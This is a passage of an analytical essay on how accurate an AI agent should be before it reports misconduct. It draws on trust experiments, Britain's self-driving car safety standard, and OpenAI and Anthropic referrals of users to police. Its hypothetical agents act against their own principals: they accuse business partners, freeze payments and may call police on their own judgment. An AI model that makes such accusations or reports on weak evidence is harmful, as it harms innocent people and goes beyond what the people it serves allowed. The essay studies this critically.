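How people react to a mistake may depend less on who made it than on how obvious it was. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman (2026) ran four experiments on blatant mistakes, meaning those that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These put people off an algorithm more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot, both for a predictive model in an estimation task and for a large language model in a reasoning task. In both tasks, people avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. The researchers also repeated an influential earlier study and found that blatant mistakes seemed to contribute to the aversion to algorithms there.

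If this carries over to judgments of misconduct, the exporter's agent would lose a lot of trust if it accused a broker of being unlicensed when the licence was in the same folder as the invoices. It would lose less if it misread an ambiguous clause in the broker's contract. An accountant would lose about as much trust as the agent for either mistake. An agent could still lose more trust than an accountant with the same error rate if more of its errors were blatant. Its developer could then protect trust by eliminating the blatant errors first, even if they were not the most common.

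In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people a generative AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing they would receive 50 cents if it succeeded. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to reduce reliance more, since people find such failures surprising. But the average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

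Bids fell as errors increased, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate participants had just watched, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. The bids therefore fell by 6 cents while the tool's apparent value fell by 20, which suggests that participants didn't overreact to the additional errors. They bid little even when the tool rarely failed, possibly because they had to write its instructions themselves and doubted their ability to do so. But they didn't abandon it at the first sign of error. There was no human alternative, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been more forgiving of a person.

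### Accusations

No published experiment seems to have tested how people react when an AI wrongly accuses someone of misconduct or reports an innocent person to the authorities. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) is related, but it examines how honest people are when a person or an algorithm audits them.

The closest work concerns lie detection. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people short accounts of events such as a car accident or a missed deadline, half of them deceptive. Each account came with the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector, which was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others. Participants gave their own verdict on a 100-point scale from lie to truth.

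Participants' verdicts were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end of the scale than the detector's when it classified an account as a lie, but only 5 points closer to the deceptive end when it classified one as true. They also disagreed more with the detector's accusations when its confidence was higher. The scale accounts for some of this, because a person who stays near the middle will be further from a confident verdict than from a hesitant one. But the same would apply to verdicts that an account was true, and disagreement with those didn't grow with confidence.

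The discounting made participants less accurate than the better detector. Given a randomly chosen true account and a randomly chosen lie, that detector would rate the lie as more deceptive about 90% of the time, compared with 76% for participants who had its help.

These people may have been reluctant to call anyone a liar, whatever the source of the advice. Loconte and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test advice from a human expert. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), most people were hesitant to accuse others. But when a lie-detection algorithm was available, a minority requested its prediction and consistently relied on it to accuse others. A compliance officer might therefore dismiss an agent's well-founded report, while a manager who already wanted to get rid of a broker might ask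 the agent for grounds and accept weak ones.

Judging by the research as a whole, people who see an AI make a false report will probably trust its later reports less, and perhaps less than they would trust a human who made the same mistake, at least while human reporters are the norm. The research doesn't support an estimate of how much less, because the participants were placing small bets or reading about strangers, and none had lost a contract or a job to a false accusation.

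Losing trust in a machine is also different from blaming it. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes a study by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk. When harm resulted, participants blamed an AI less than they blamed a human or a corporation for the same decision. After a false report, the broker might stop trusting the agent but direct her anger at the company that deployed it.

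### When one error predicts the next

It can be rational to react more strongly to a machine's mistake. Suppose an accountant and an AI agent each wrongly report 1% of lawful payments. The accountant's mistakes come from tiredness and occur at random, while the agent's all come from misunderstanding fast-track fees, which make up 1% of lawful payments. If each wrongly reports a fast-track fee, the accountant still has a 1% chance of misjudging the next one, but the agent will almost certainly misjudge it.

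A firm that pays fast-track fees every month should therefore lose far more confidence in the agent than in the accountant, while a firm that never pays them should prefer the agent, because it makes no other false reports. Judging the agent more harshly is rational here if the harshness is confined to the kind of case it got wrong. The flaw would justify barring the agent from reporting fast-track fees until its developer has corrected it, but not holding all the agent's reports to a higher standard, because its overall error rate is the same as the accountant's.

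In four of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were right that the model couldn't learn, since its formula was fixed, but they were too optimistic about themselves. In the experiment where everyone practised with feedback, their average error was 29.1 percentiles during practice and 28.6 afterwards, while the model's was still under 23. An AI agent may also not learn from a correction the way an employee does, unless the developer retrains it or the company changes its instructions. Whether this makes it worse than the employee depends on how much the employee learns.

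Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants, on wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's failure lowered their opinion of other humans.

Manoli and colleagues found something similar for deliberate wrongdoing. Their participants read about an assistant called Ezal, who installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind with work. When Ezal was an AI, participants thought worse of AIs in general, but when Ezal was a human, they didn't think worse of humans in general. In an earlier experiment on attitudes to narrower groups, a bad human assistant harmed the reputation of human assistants about as much as a bad chatbot harmed that of chatbots.

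Because models' errors are correlated, it is reasonable to distrust every copy of a model that has made a false report, and to distrust other companies' models slightly. It isn't reasonable to distrust all AI systems equally, because a carefully tested agent would then lose credibility when a poorly tested one made mistakes. Equal distrust also weakens each developer's incentive to avoid false reports, because its competitors bear part of the damage to trust. This is a reason to hold all developers to a minimum standard, although that standard need not be higher than a human expert's accuracy.

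### Does less forgiveness justify a higher standard?

Supporters of a higher standard can argue that lost trust does harm, whether or not the distrust is reasonable. If a compliance officer stops reading an agent's reports after a few false ones, real fraud continues to hurt its victims, even if she stopped because of bias.

The threshold formula can include this harm. For example, an internal flag with F = 1 and M = 4 has a threshold of 0.2. If each false report by the agent leads the officer to dismiss, on average, half of a true report she would otherwise have acted on, F rises by 2 and the threshold rises to 3/7, or about 0.43. If a false report by the accountant leads her to dismiss only a tenth of a true report, the accountant's threshold rises to about 0.26. The agent should then need stronger evidence than the accountant, even if both judge equally well. No experiment has measured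 these quantities for misconduct reports, so the size of the difference is a guess.

But the experiments by Tariq and colleagues, which are among the clearest evidence that people forgive machines less, were about missed cases. If the public is just as unforgiving when it learns that an agent saw a fraud and kept silent, M rises too. If the harm from both errors doubles, the threshold doesn't change. The agent would need to be more accurate to keep the public's trust, but it shouldn't become more reluctant to report. False reports probably damage trust more than missed cases do, because they are more likely to be discovered.

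Making an AI more accurate than humans may win it little trust unless its developer also convinces people that it is more accurate. Participants moved the lie detector's accusations 17 points towards the truthful end of the scale if their detector was right 89% of the time, and 22 points if it was right 54% of the time. They therefore discounted the better detector's accusations by only about a quarter less. In the meta-analysis by Li and colleagues, an AI's reliability made no significant difference to acceptance, but acceptance was 0.48 standard deviations higher when people thought the AI was more capable than humans at the task.

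Defenders of parity object that people's bias against machines doesn't justify holding machines to a higher standard. If clients forgave young auditors less than older ones for the same mistakes, few people would conclude that young auditors must be more accurate before they may sign a report. The comparison isn't perfect, because an unfair standard wrongs the young auditor and probably doesn't wrong the AI agent. But an unfair standard also harms the people whom the auditor's reports would have protected, and a needlessly strict standard for agents would do the same kind of harm.

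Antoniou distinguishes two sources of aversion: a belief that algorithms are less able, and a dislike of using them whatever their ability. A company can check whether its agent makes more mistakes than an accountant, as people may believe. If it does, the agent hasn't reached parity and already may not act under the expert-human standard. If it doesn't, the company can publish the agent's record. A dislike that persists after people have seen the record is harder to deal with. A company may have to allow for it, as it might for customers who insist on speaking to a person, but the dislike isn't evidence about whether the agent's accusations are sound.

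Public forgiveness is also an unstable basis for a standard, because it depends on whether people or machines conventionally do the work. In the loudspeaker experiment, 48% of people recommended an erring human when humans were conventional, but only 7% did when algorithms were conventional. If standards followed forgiveness, accountants would have to be more accurate than agents once most companies used agents to check their ledgers. Agents would face the strictest standard while they were rare and a looser one once thousands of companies relied on the same model, when a shared mistake could harm the most people.

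## A regulatory precedent: the safety standard for self-driving cars

British lawmakers have faced a similar choice over whether self-driving cars should match good human drivers or exceed them. They started from the *careful and competent driver*, which the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes as the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely.

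### How Britain arrived at parity

In January 2022 the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, known together as the Law Commissions, published a joint report on self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, lists the three standards they had considered:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, meaning a crash for which that driver is to blame
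- safer, overall, than the average human driver

Being safer than the average driver is the least demanding standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A car could also meet that standard while being worse than people at noticing cyclists at dusk, if it made up for this elsewhere. A driver who never causes a crash is close to perfect, although other people can still run into them.

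An AI that judges misconduct could be held to the same three standards. It could be required to judge as well as the bookkeeper who has never seen a bribery case (the average driver), to judge as well as the forensic accountant (the careful and competent driver), or never to make an avoidable false report (the driver who never causes a crash).

Everyone who answered the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions therefore recommended that the law require a minister to publish a standard. When the government proposed a standard of "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

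The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 left partly open whether self-driving cars should match human drivers or exceed them. It requires the minister to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer than they would be without those vehicles. A car can achieve the first aim without contributing to the second. For example, if only driving instructors bought self-driving cars, and the cars drove exactly as safely as the instructors, the roads would be no safer.

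In June 2026 the department proposed to set the minimum standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. It gave several reasons for not going higher. Nobody had defined a higher standard, and many of the behaviours people suggested for one, such as obeying traffic rules, were ones they also listed under careful and competent driving. A draft United Nations regulation also used the careful and competent driver, so a stricter British rule could impose extra requirements on manufacturers. That would probably delay the cars and any reduction in deaths and injuries they might bring.

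The complaint about definition is weaker than it looks, because it is just as hard to show statistically that a car equals a careful driver as to show that it is better. Small trials can't supply enough data for either comparison, police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures arrive only after the cars are on the road. The same problems affect a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, which the department also refused to set.

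The department's solution is to test how the car behaves. Its ten draft principles include anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with emergency services. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter test of the same kind for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a "careful and competent" driver much more strictly than the phrase suggests, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

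### What the objectors wanted

The objections came mainly from an earlier call for evidence, which drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's summary of those responses, reports that a number of respondents thought careful and competent driving was too low a standard. Some thought the standard implied that the government accepted the present number of deaths. Others pointed out that the cars can detect objects better than people can and never get distracted, so matching a person would waste their abilities. Several noted that the public already holds railways and airlines to stricter standards than it does drivers.

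Respondents worried that self-driving cars might vary less than people and so be "consistently wrong in certain scenarios", and that a car might not recognise when it had misunderstood a situation. The equivalent problems for an AI that reports misconduct are correlated errors and poor calibration. Requiring a lower average error rate doesn't fully address either, because a model that is excellent overall can still misjudge every fast-track fee.

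Supporters of parity with human drivers replied that a higher standard would mean longer checks, higher costs and fewer companies able to enter the market. One respondent thought it might make the cars seem too cautious to other road users. Some on both sides could accept a compromise that sets "careful and competent" as the minimum standard and has the government review it as the technology improves.

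### What has happened since

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation", as one would expect from an industry association. The government doesn't seem to have published a decision by early December. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the final principles would come before it in 2027, subject to the consultation's outcome. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

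London's politicians have been more sceptical. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is unconvinced that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's complicated streets. It also cites public demand for "a higher reassurance of safety" from driverless vehicles, which could mean safer cars or better proof that the cars are as safe as the companies claim.

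The UN regulation is also unfinished. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards approved two regulations in June. FIA, the international motoring federation, regards them as the start of a framework that will need refining. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But a United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the regulation on approving these vehicles. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027. The regulation would require automated vehicles to be no less safe than a competent and careful human driver.

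Britain and the UN forum have therefore both leaned towards parity with a good driver. Neither has adopted parity with the average one.

### What the public asks for

Surveys suggest that many people want more than that. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. A self-driving car had to be four to five times as safe as a human-driven one for the same share of people to tolerate it.

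Such answers are hard to turn into a rule. People find it difficult to judge very small risks, and accepting a risk in a questionnaire has no consequences for them. A demand about traffic accidents is also hard to apply to accusations. If people wanted a reporting AI to be five times as safe as an accountant who wrongly reports 10% of lawful firms, they might mean that it should wrongly report 2% of them, or that it should cause a fifth as much total harm, which would also depend on the misconduct it missed.

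People may want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers partly because they think they themselves drive more safely than average. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 88% of the American participants placed themselves in the safer half of drivers, an example of what psychologists call the better-than-average effect. Someone who believes this about her own driving will see a car that matches the average driver as a step down. She may ask for a car that is "safer than people" when she wants one about as safe as she thinks she is.

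The British government's research fits this explanation. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately to question experts and discuss examples. Before the workshops, 38% of those surveyed thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for self-driving cars. Afterwards, 73% did. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 45% to 17%, while opposition fell only from 17% to 11%.

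Participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver. The researchers had shown them a graph that ranked driving from dangerous to careful and competent, and described the top as a "golden standard". A different graph might have produced less support. Participants also disagreed about how high the standard was. One put half of all drivers in the careful and competent group, while others thought the group should include only the best 5%.

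A non-driver in Norfolk still didn't think the benchmark should be "based on humans and what humans do", and others in that group compared the cars to surgeons. But a non-driver in Leicester argued that we should give automated cars the same chance as human drivers, since we don't ban everyone from driving after one accident.

These disagreements matter for misconduct too, because many people who say an AI must judge better than humans before it accuses anyone may be thinking of the average employee. A standard based on the forensic accountant's judgment could satisfy them. It wouldn't satisfy people like the Norfolk non-driver, who object to using any human as the measure.

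The workshops also suggest that people overestimate how well a competent human would do. Participants who considered example road incidents often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. People who learn that an AI agent missed a fraud may likewise assume that any competent accountant would have caught it, although frauds often run for a year before anyone notices. An AI could therefore meet the expert-human standard and still seem to fall short of it.

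A higher standard could still be useful if it persuaded people to use the cars. The department cites a separate survey report by the consultancy DG Cities, *Safety first?*, which found that raising safety above the careful and competent level could significantly increase public support.

### How safe the cars are now

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has the largest driving record. It reports that its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers across 220 million miles to March 2026. That is a reduction by a factor of about 17, well beyond the factor of four or five at which Liu and colleagues found people would tolerate self-driving cars. The Department for Transport relied on an older figure in its consultation, an 85% reduction over 56.7 million miles.

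It also cited a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers overall. Claims are a useful check because they begin with someone reporting harm from a car, whereas crash statistics depend on how the company classifies each event. But Waymo supplied the data for this study too.

All these comparisons are with ordinary drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so they don't directly test the British standard. If ordinary drivers had 100 serious crashes over a certain distance and careful ones had 30, a car with 6 would be five times as safe as the careful drivers. Nobody has a reliable count of how often careful and competent drivers crash, but they would have to be about 17 times as safe as ordinary drivers to match Waymo's figure. That would be surprising, since careful drivers also get hit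 by careless ones.

Sceptics also argue, according to the London Assembly's *How safe are robocabs*, that comparisons between human-driven and autonomous vehicles mislead because the conditions differ, and that autonomous vehicles have not driven far enough for anyone to judge their safety. The first objection applies to any use of results from a few American cities to predict results in London. The strength of the second depends on the kind of crash. 220 million miles is a lot for judging serious injuries, but still rather little for judging deaths, which are much rarer.

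The department acknowledges that the results come from one operator and may differ elsewhere. Its draft principles say that any comparison with human drivers should use data from similar places and circumstances, and that the drivers should be sober, attentive and law-abiding. A fair test of a reporting agent would need the same care. Doing better than tired accountants at a large retailer would be weak evidence that an agent could match an alert accountant at a machinery exporter.

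### The cost of waiting

A well-known argument supports the department's concern about delay. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands more.

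The immediate gain from a slightly safer car is small. If 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and cars that are 10% safer do a tenth of the driving, they prevent about ten deaths a year. The large totals depend on developers learning from early cars and so improving them sooner, and on more people already using the cars by the time they are much safer. The argument is therefore weaker if developers can learn as much from simulation and supervised trials, or if a few early deaths turn the public against the cars.

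Using an imperfect AI to report misconduct can also do more good than waiting for a better one, but only if its reports do less harm than silence. Take the confined agent, the least accurate reviewer in the example of 100 exporters. If a missed report does four times as much harm as a false one, a company that waits for a better agent suffers 33 more units of harm for every 100 sets of accounts that nobody else reads. If a false report does nine times as much harm as a missed one, waiting reduces harm by 123 units. This reasoning therefore favors letting a moderately accurate agent flag cases internally but not letting it call the police.

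Critics of the argument object that a total doesn't show who is harmed. The people killed by an early self-driving car may not be the people it would have saved. The separation is sharper with accusations, because an honest broker who is wrongly accused gains nothing when the agent exposes fraud at other firms. Under the British draft, the cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which addresses part of this problem. A company could apply the same rule to its agent by checking, even when the overall rate of false reports is low, whether they fall mostly on one group, such as small foreign brokers.

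Companies can also reduce what they lose by waiting if they run an agent on real work and have it record what it would have reported, without sending anything. The developer learns from the agent's mistakes, and nobody faces an accusation. This works only while the reviewers treat the records as a test. Once a reviewer reads convincing evidence of a current fraud, she can hardly ignore it, and the test becomes an internal reporting channel.

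### How much proof to ask for

In Britain, the manufacturer must prove that a car passes the self-driving test before anyone may use it on the road without a human monitoring it. The minister must then report every year on the performance of all such cars.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), an earlier RAND study, showed why statistics alone can't establish that a self-driving car is safe enough before it goes on sale. The American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, which exceeds even Waymo's 220 million miles.

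This figure comes from the rule of three, which also applies to false reports. If an agent wrongly reports a fraction r of innocent cases, its chance of making no false reports in n independent innocent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a false-report rate of r with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%. For small r, this takes about 3/r cases.

The limit of 1 in 100,000 for an observer of ordinary office tasks requires about 300,000 innocent cases without a false report. With one false report, the number rises to about 474,000, and with two, to about 630,000.

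An agent also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. With a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, it would get through 300,000 cases without a mistake only 5% of the time. At 1 in a million, it would do so about 74% of the time. A developer who must prove parity with an expert therefore usually has to build something better than the expert. Requiring strong proof of parity may provide some of what people want from a higher standard.

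If copies of a model together handle 10 million tasks a day, collecting 300,000 cases takes about 43 minutes. To count false reports, reviewers need to investigate only the tasks the agent reports. If one task in 10,000 involves misconduct, about 30 of the 300,000 will, and an agent that catches 90% of those will give reviewers about 27 true reports to investigate, plus any false ones.

Counting missed reports takes far more work. One reviewer would have to examine nearly 300,000 unreported tasks to find the three or so guilty cases that the agent missed, which would take about 75 years at half an hour per task. Testers can avoid this by planting known cases of misconduct among the tasks, but then they learn only how well the agent detects the kinds of misconduct they think of.

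The cases must also vary. If 300,000 tasks include only three fast-track payments, the test gives little information about them. The British department has the same problem because safety varies with the type of road, and it plans to combine simulation, test tracks and real driving.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A crash leaves damage that people can inspect. Some minor collisions go unrecorded, but a regulator usually knows about serious ones and often has a recording. The UN regulation requires each car to store safety data for this purpose. Investigators of misconduct, however, can work for a month and still not establish what happened. One unresolved report is enough to spoil the test of 300,000 cases, because if the person reported was innocent, the result shows only that the rate of false reports is below about 1 in 63,000.

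Human performance is also better measured in driving than in accounting. Governments publish deaths per mile, so people can argue about whether a car should be as safe as the average driver or five times as safe and know roughly what they are asking for. Nobody has recorded how many of 100,000 lawful ledgers an accountant would wrongly report if she had to judge each one. Until someone does, a rule that an AI must be "five times as accurate as an expert" has no definite meaning for ordinary work.

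The British method of testing behaviour may therefore be more useful for AI agents than the British standard itself. An examiner can check whether an agent looks for the broker's contract before accusing anyone, considers lawful explanations, and stops when it lacks the records to decide. The draft principle that a car should drive itself only within the limits of its design suggests that an agent should report only the kinds of misconduct it has passed tests on. But an agent that follows careful procedures can still judge wrongly. The department assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will be about as safe as careful drivers, and it can check this through annual monitoring. Monitoring an agent would reveal its false reports much more reliably than the misconduct it missed.

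Trust in safety evidence also depends on who produces it. When the Department for Transport's researchers asked workshop participants what evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world figures on crashes and injuries. Participants distrusted information directly from manufacturers. Most of the published evidence on whether AI models report wrongdoing appropriately comes from the companies that make them.

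The speed of the decision differs too. A car has to brake or swerve before anyone could review its choice, so its safety depends on its own judgment. The same is true of an agent that freezes payments by itself, but an internal flag can wait until the compliance officer reads the broker's contract on Monday. This chance for review weakens the case for holding an agent that flags misconduct to a higher standard than a human who does the same.

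The largest difference is that a self-driving car replaces a driver, whereas a reporting AI usually adds an accuser. The replaced driver can't make mistakes on that journey, but a company's employees can still report one another after it installs an agent. Suppose the forensic accountant from the example of 100 exporters works alongside an equally accurate agent whose mistakes are independent of hers. Either can report an exporter, and an exporter reported by both counts once.

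| | Bribery cases missed (of 20) | Lawful firms reported (of 80) | Total harm if F = 1, M = 4 | Total harm if F = 9, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant alone | 5 | 8 | 28 | 77 |
| Agent instead of her | 5 | 8 | 28 | 77 |
| Both | 1.25 | 15.2 | 20.2 | 138 |

If the agent replaces the accountant, parity leaves everything as it was, which is why parity is a natural minimum for cars. If the agent works alongside her, together they miss far fewer bribes but accuse almost twice as many honest firms. That is better where a missed report does more harm than a false one, as with internal flags, but much worse where a false report does more harm. Adding an agent that is as good as an expert can therefore make things worse.

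Supporters of parity can answer that a second driver would also be a problem if both drivers could steer the same car. The company could require the accountant and the agent to agree before anyone calls the police. If their errors were independent, they would then wrongly report fewer than 1 of the 80 lawful firms but miss nearly 9 of the 20 bribery cases. With F = 9 and M = 1, total harm would fall to about 16, lower than for either of them alone and slightly lower than the 20 from never reporting. This improvement comes from how the company combines the two judgments and doesn't require the agent or the accountant to become more accurate.

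The second aim of the Automated Vehicles Act, that the roads as a whole be safer with the cars than without them, suits this situation better than the comparison with a careful driver. A company could check whether reporting as a whole is better with its agent than without it by counting the honest firms accused and the frauds missed across all reporters, human and machine. An agent could pass every test against an expert and still fail to improve reporting overall.

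## Cases from deployed systems: missed, founded and false reports

Companies that run chatbots already report some of their users to the police. Typically, software scans conversations for signs of danger, and staff read what it flags and decide whether to report the user. These users are principals, but most publicised reports concern possible future violence. That is harder to judge than fraud, because the exporter has either paid bribes or not, while someone who writes about shooting people may not know whether she will ever do it.

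### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and wounded at least 25. Police identified the attacker as an 18-year-old who died at the scene. She had used ChatGPT. Sixteen days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company's automated system had detected her account in June 2025. Staff considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report her, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

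A ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the case, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some of them took the descriptions as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, but the managers decided against it.

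People therefore made the final decision. The software's threshold for picking out conversations for staff to read should be much lower than the threshold for calling the police, so the software did not necessarily judge better than they did.

The staff's disagreement also makes it unclear which human judgment an AI should match. An AI could have agreed with some of the employees by recommending a report, or with the managers by recommending only a ban.

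Families and officials have since sued OpenAI. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, the reviewers' judgment was sound and their superiors ignored it, so a stricter test of accuracy would not have helped. Outsiders can't easily check the allegation. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California, and its attorney general says the company has refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

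In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. His apology doesn't show that the reviewers were careless, because a reasonable decision can turn out terribly. No one knows whether a report would have prevented the attack, which came eight months after the ban. The attacker also had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, even though it has a system for catching banned users who return.

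### A lower threshold and more reports

When OpenAI banned the first account, its staff could refer a user to the police only if they saw a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but it no longer expects the user to have discussed a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would now report the account it banned in June 2025.

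She also wrote that work on the new criteria had begun "several months" earlier, which would be before the attack. A new threshold normally applies only to new cases. If staff had reviewed the accounts they had already banned, they might have reported this one in time, though they would also have had to reread many harmless ones.

The number of harmless people the looser rule catches depends on how many users write such things and never hurt anyone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people discuss violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons. Suppose 1,000 users a year write what the attacker wrote, and one of them goes on to kill. Reporting all of them is then worthwhile only if a missed report does more than 999 times as much harm as a false one. Many people would accept that ratio for a mass shooting. But if a police visit would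 prevent only one such attack in ten, the ratio has to exceed about 10,000.

OpenAI has published one figure since the change, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. If requests continued at that rate, OpenAI made roughly one referral for every two requests it received.

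OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and cited two news stories. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that the man is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

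The accusation and the denial don't establish whether he was dangerous. If OpenAI left out the replies, the investigators would have had trouble telling a plan from a story the chatbot was helping him write. The dates also imply he was arrested around 20 June, so his case can't be one of the 200 referrals OpenAI counted from July onwards.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing how often its referrals were mistaken. Meanwhile, it is giving the software more power over milder measures. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. A novelist who loses a chat can start another, but a call to the police is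 much harder to undo, and OpenAI still has staff review the software's flags before making one.

### Threats that Anthropic reported

Anthropic made at least three reports about Claude users between August and November 2026. The first concerned a man in San Francisco who wrote on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts the case from local reporting. Anthropic called the police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him. An Anthropic spokesperson said the process had worked "as intended".

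A Florida woman told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, according to her arrest report. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to Constantin (2026), in *'You are never truly anonymous'*, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human team reviewed them because of their severity, then reported them to the police. Deputies arrested the woman at home, and she now faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used AI like a "diary".

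She has been charged but not convicted. Even a conviction might not settle whether she would have carried out a mass shooting, because the Florida law covers written threats of one. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that Anthropic considered the threat credible, but the company had not commented publicly by early October.

In the third case, a man in South Korea told Claude on 24 November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by courier. Anthropic passed the message and his user information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. According to Global Times' *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), which cites a Korean newspaper, the police traced him through his IP address and went to his home on 2 December, with a tactical unit standing by. He told them he had been angry about the chatbot's answers and had meant the threat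 as a joke. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the police found nothing dangerous and closed the case. Press accounts don't identify who at Anthropic decided to make the report.

It isn't obvious whether this was a false report. Anthropic was right that the man had written a threat, and unlike the honest broker, he had no innocent document to produce. But he apparently posed no danger, which was the reason for sending the police. The San Francisco case has the same ambiguity. If a developer counts a report as correct whenever the user really typed the words, its reports will almost always be correct, because the company has the text. Both of these reports may be mistakes if the user must also have meant the words.

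Anthropic or its staff were also the target in both cases. The company's own employees would suffer the harm from ignoring a real threat, while the user bears most of the harm from a false report, so the company has a reason to report on weaker evidence than a neutral reviewer would need. That doesn't make the reports unreasonable. Brinsa notes that within days of the San Francisco messages, guards at Anthropic's office stopped a visitor who had announced that one of its executives would die.

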